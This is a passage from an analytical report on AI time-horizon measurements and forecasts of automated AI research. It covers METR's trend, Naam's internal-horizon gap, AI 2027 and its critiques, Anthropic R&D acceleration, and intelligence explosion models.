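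Naam also compares the companies' figures with those of the best models available on 1 September, whose scores convert to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If his main ratios use the same internal figures, the converted horizons in those ratios are between six and seven hours.

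Naam's 12-minute figure is consistent with OpenAI's published success rates. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two October rates at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges), gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This estimate is rough because it extends the curve far below two hours, but it suggests that Naam's figure is not an artefact of an unusual calculation.

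The 26.7-hour figure is much less reliable. With METR's usual slope, the 27-hour 50% horizon that METR measured in November would mean an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, a fifth of what the ECI conversion gives. Dividing five and a half hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio of about 27, so the ratio of 133 comes mostly from a fault in the conversion. The ratio of 33 is more reliable because it is close to what METR's own measurements would give.

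In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. If Anthropic is far ahead, that could affect the comparison with the best available models, but it wouldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they match each company's data with the scores of corresponding models. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures.

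Impossible tasks matter more, such as when a researcher asks an agent to make a wrong idea work or to fix something it has no permission to change. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, agents could never exceed 80% success overall, however short the task. Removing those tasks would raise the October success rates to 57.5% and 44%, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 minutes. This large correction would close only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

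Part of the gap may also arise because METR's human times are for newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI's may be for its own researchers. If a newcomer would take five times as long as a researcher who knows the project, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to less than sevenfold. Correcting for impossible tasks as well would reduce it to between two- and threefold. Neither assumption comes from data, and other biases make the gap look too small. For example, researchers probably avoid giving agents work they expect them to fail at, which would make the internal horizons too long.

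The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is unsurprising, because METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the difference. His figures are a stronger objection to reading a horizon as the length of a job that staff could safely hand over to an AI.

Naam's other claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. The published rates show similarly slow growth at 80% over a longer period, but not at 50%. Applying the same rough curve to the March rates gives these results:

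| OpenAI's internal horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents improved quickly at tasks of several hours, but the curve of success rate against task length became flatter, which limited growth in the 80% horizon. Impossible or badly specified tasks could produce this pattern, since better agents would still fail at them, but so could real unreliability on simple work. The 80% estimates lie far outside the range of the data, and small errors in the four success rates would change them considerably. The 50% estimates are closer to the data and suggest that agents' horizon on real research tasks is much shorter than on METR's suite and growing somewhat more slowly.

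## How do forecasters get from the trend to transformative AI, and does the step hold?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters rely on four premises to get there from METR's trend: time horizons keep growing quickly, AI with a long enough horizon can take over the coding at an AI company, automated coding speeds up AI research, and faster research leads to AI that can do most other work. Horizons have kept growing so far, and METR has found signs that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. But nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to automate coding, and the best-known forecasters who use the trend no longer rely on it alone.

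### From hours to months of work

METR made the first extrapolation in its 2025 paper, estimating when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. New employees often need about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn how a particular company works. If the trend since 2019 continued, AI would get there between late 2028 and early 2031, most likely in late 2029. On the faster 2024–25 trend, there was a 50% chance it would get there in 2027 or early 2028. These ranges account only for errors in measuring the past trend. METR was more worried that its tasks might not represent real work and that the growth rate might change.

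With a constant doubling time D, the wait is

time to target = D × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The table starts from the 27 hours METR measured in November 2026.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

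Forecast dates are not very sensitive to errors in today's horizon. If horizons on real work were 33 times shorter, as Naam calculates for OpenAI, the dates at the faster pace would be about 18 months later. This assumes the gap stays constant, but Naam argues that it is widening.

### AI 2027 and the superhuman coder

A date for month-long tasks helps forecast research automation only if someone can tell what an AI with that horizon could do. The AI Futures Project tried to work this out in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* in April 2025. It defined a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each chose the 80% horizon at which they thought an AI would qualify. Lifland chose ten years of work, to allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real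 engineering, while Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

Both started from a time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months. They gave exponential growth about a 40% chance and superexponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, another 40%. They then added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and shortened the total because AI would speed up research along the way.

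If the first doubling takes time T, then n superexponential doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10T, which is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. The next table gives the time to each forecaster's threshold before adjusting for cost and faster research.

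| Threshold (80% horizon) | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 80. That gap changes the forecast date by more than two years on the exponential curve but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. The superexponential forecast depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling gets easier.

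*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, directs much of its criticism at that assumption. The date on which the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters also allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

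The case for acceleration is therefore mostly conceptual. The AI 2027 team argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. Titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. METR's paper gives a different reason to expect acceleration. An AI that could do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to become superexponential before such an AI existed. But this argument doesn't show when the acceleration would begin. And because people fail more often on longer tasks, even an AI as good as people might have a finite horizon.

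Titotal also objected to the formula used to account for faster research. Applied to past years, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

Lifland checked the critique before titotal published it and accepted parts of it. He agreed to drop one argument for superexponential growth, added uncertainty to the 10% figure and confirmed that a widely shared graph did not come from the model. The team defended publishing an imperfect model, saying this opened their reasoning to criticism. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the scrutiny but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

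At the end of the year, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made a larger revision. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. This moved the forecast toward titotal's objection.

### The search for a better threshold

The new model replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model still used a time horizon to mark the milestone. In the April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029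 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. He changed it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is reasonable to consider, but it shows how much the threshold depends on judgment.

By August the group had acknowledged the problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

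time to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is the current uplift, U is the uplift at which the milestone arrives and D is the doubling time of u − 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for D, which put the milestone about 21 months away, in May 2028.

The forecasters are less uncertain about the required uplift than about the required horizon, but current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help them most were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the forecast is spring 2029 if current uplift is 1.2 and autumn 2027 if it is 4.

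All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The forecasters still disagreed in their overall forecasts from August, which assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
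| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In November the group changed its forecasts again, mainly because of evidence from inside Anthropic. METR staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

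In the main published measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

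Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's access to that evidence still makes the guess more credible than a company's account of itself.

METR's own time horizons don't show a similar doubling of pace. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November was no shorter than the one METR had measured in January for models released since 2024. This may be because companies' best models are not public. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included.

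In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. At this milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November forecast draws on several methods.

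| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Extending AI's progress in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in AI's research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
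| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic and all of them assume that roughly a year of unusually fast progress will continue. The AI Futures Model also did not predict the speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version gave a chance of under 4% of reaching 1.7 by November. Selecting the simulations that matched doesn't correct whatever made them so rare, and the group has not settled on an explanation. The four simple extrapolations do not use time horizons directly.

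### From faster research to transformative AI

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, begins with the fact that models improve through both better software and more computing power. If each had contributed half of past progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that

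speed of software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra puts the requirement at four to nine times, to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Self-reports may be too high, but the calculation shows why doubling overall progress is more significant than doubling coding speed.

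Whether such gains can keep building on themselves is a separate question. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even if the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. In the model, AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest. AI must also need less computing power for each unit of research, or the fixed supply of chips will be spread too thinly. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1:

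capability return = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

efficiency return = λη ÷ β

As AI technology improves, μ sets how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks, and η sets how fast efficiency grows. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. λ is lower when parallel research projects duplicate one another, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. With an efficiency return of 2, doubling all the research done so far would quadruple the research that the same chips can do.

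Tadepalli estimates the capability return by combining METR's trend in time horizons with an assumed distribution of task lengths. The estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

If Tadepalli is right, horizons are probably growing fast enough, and the outcome depends mainly on efficiency, which horizons don't measure. However, the 49% is not a forecast. The model leaves out limits on the computing power available for training and experiments. It also assumes that an AI's horizon shows which research tasks it can do, although in many kinds of work the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed at it.

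The last step, from automated AI research to AI that transforms the world, has the least evidence. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Their estimate assumes that automated researchers could quickly produce AI with the skills that today's models lack, including hard-to-test ones. METR's 2025 paper offered only the intuition that an AI with a one-month horizon would be transformative.

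### What could bend the trend

The main argument for a slowdown is that computing power can't keep growing as it has. In its 2025 paper, METR noted that the training compute of leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and doubted that it could grow by many more orders of magnitude within five years. METR expected this limit to slow horizon growth somewhat, but also expected more investment in better algorithms to offset part of the slowdown.

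Some recent gains may also be one-offs. METR warned in 2025 that this could be true of gains from training models to act as agents. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power to train that model. If so, progress may slow again once computing power returns to its trend.

The main argument for a speed-up is that AI is taking over more of the research. In 2025 METR predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. They have now reached 27 hours, and the Anthropic assessment suggests that METR was broadly right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR reported that AI can't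 yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

These forces can operate together. Suppose software and computing power each contributed half of past progress, and software now improves three times as fast. If computing power for training stopped growing, overall progress would fall from 2 times the old pace to 1.5 times. It would fall further if companies also had no additional computing power for experiments. AI's help with research would then have to keep growing just to offset new ideas becoming harder to find.

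The case for continued fast growth over the next year is stronger than the case for a slowdown, because METR has already measured faster progress, while the slowdown is still a prediction. Limits on computing power matter more for forecasts that extend to 2030. A return to seven-month doublings would delay month-long horizons only from 2027 to 2028, but it would delay year-long horizons by almost two years.

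### How well earlier forecasts have done

METR's original seven-month doubling time turned out to be too long. Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, it gives a horizon of about eight hours in November 2026, but the measured horizon was 27 hours. Faster estimates for recent models came closer. The 143-day doubling time in METR's revised paper, based on models from 2024 alone, gives about 21 hours, and the 3.5-month doubling time that the AI 2027 team quoted from METR for 2024–25 gives about 60 hours.

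In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by December, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. In March, after Opus 4.6's result, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The January forecast has done better so far, which illustrates the risk of changing a forecast because of one noisy measurement.

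AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but the gap was smaller than many critics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, a year of the scenario's events takes 16 to 18 months. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

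Whether time horizons have kept pace with AI 2027 depends on which of its forecasts is used. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which contained an error. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.
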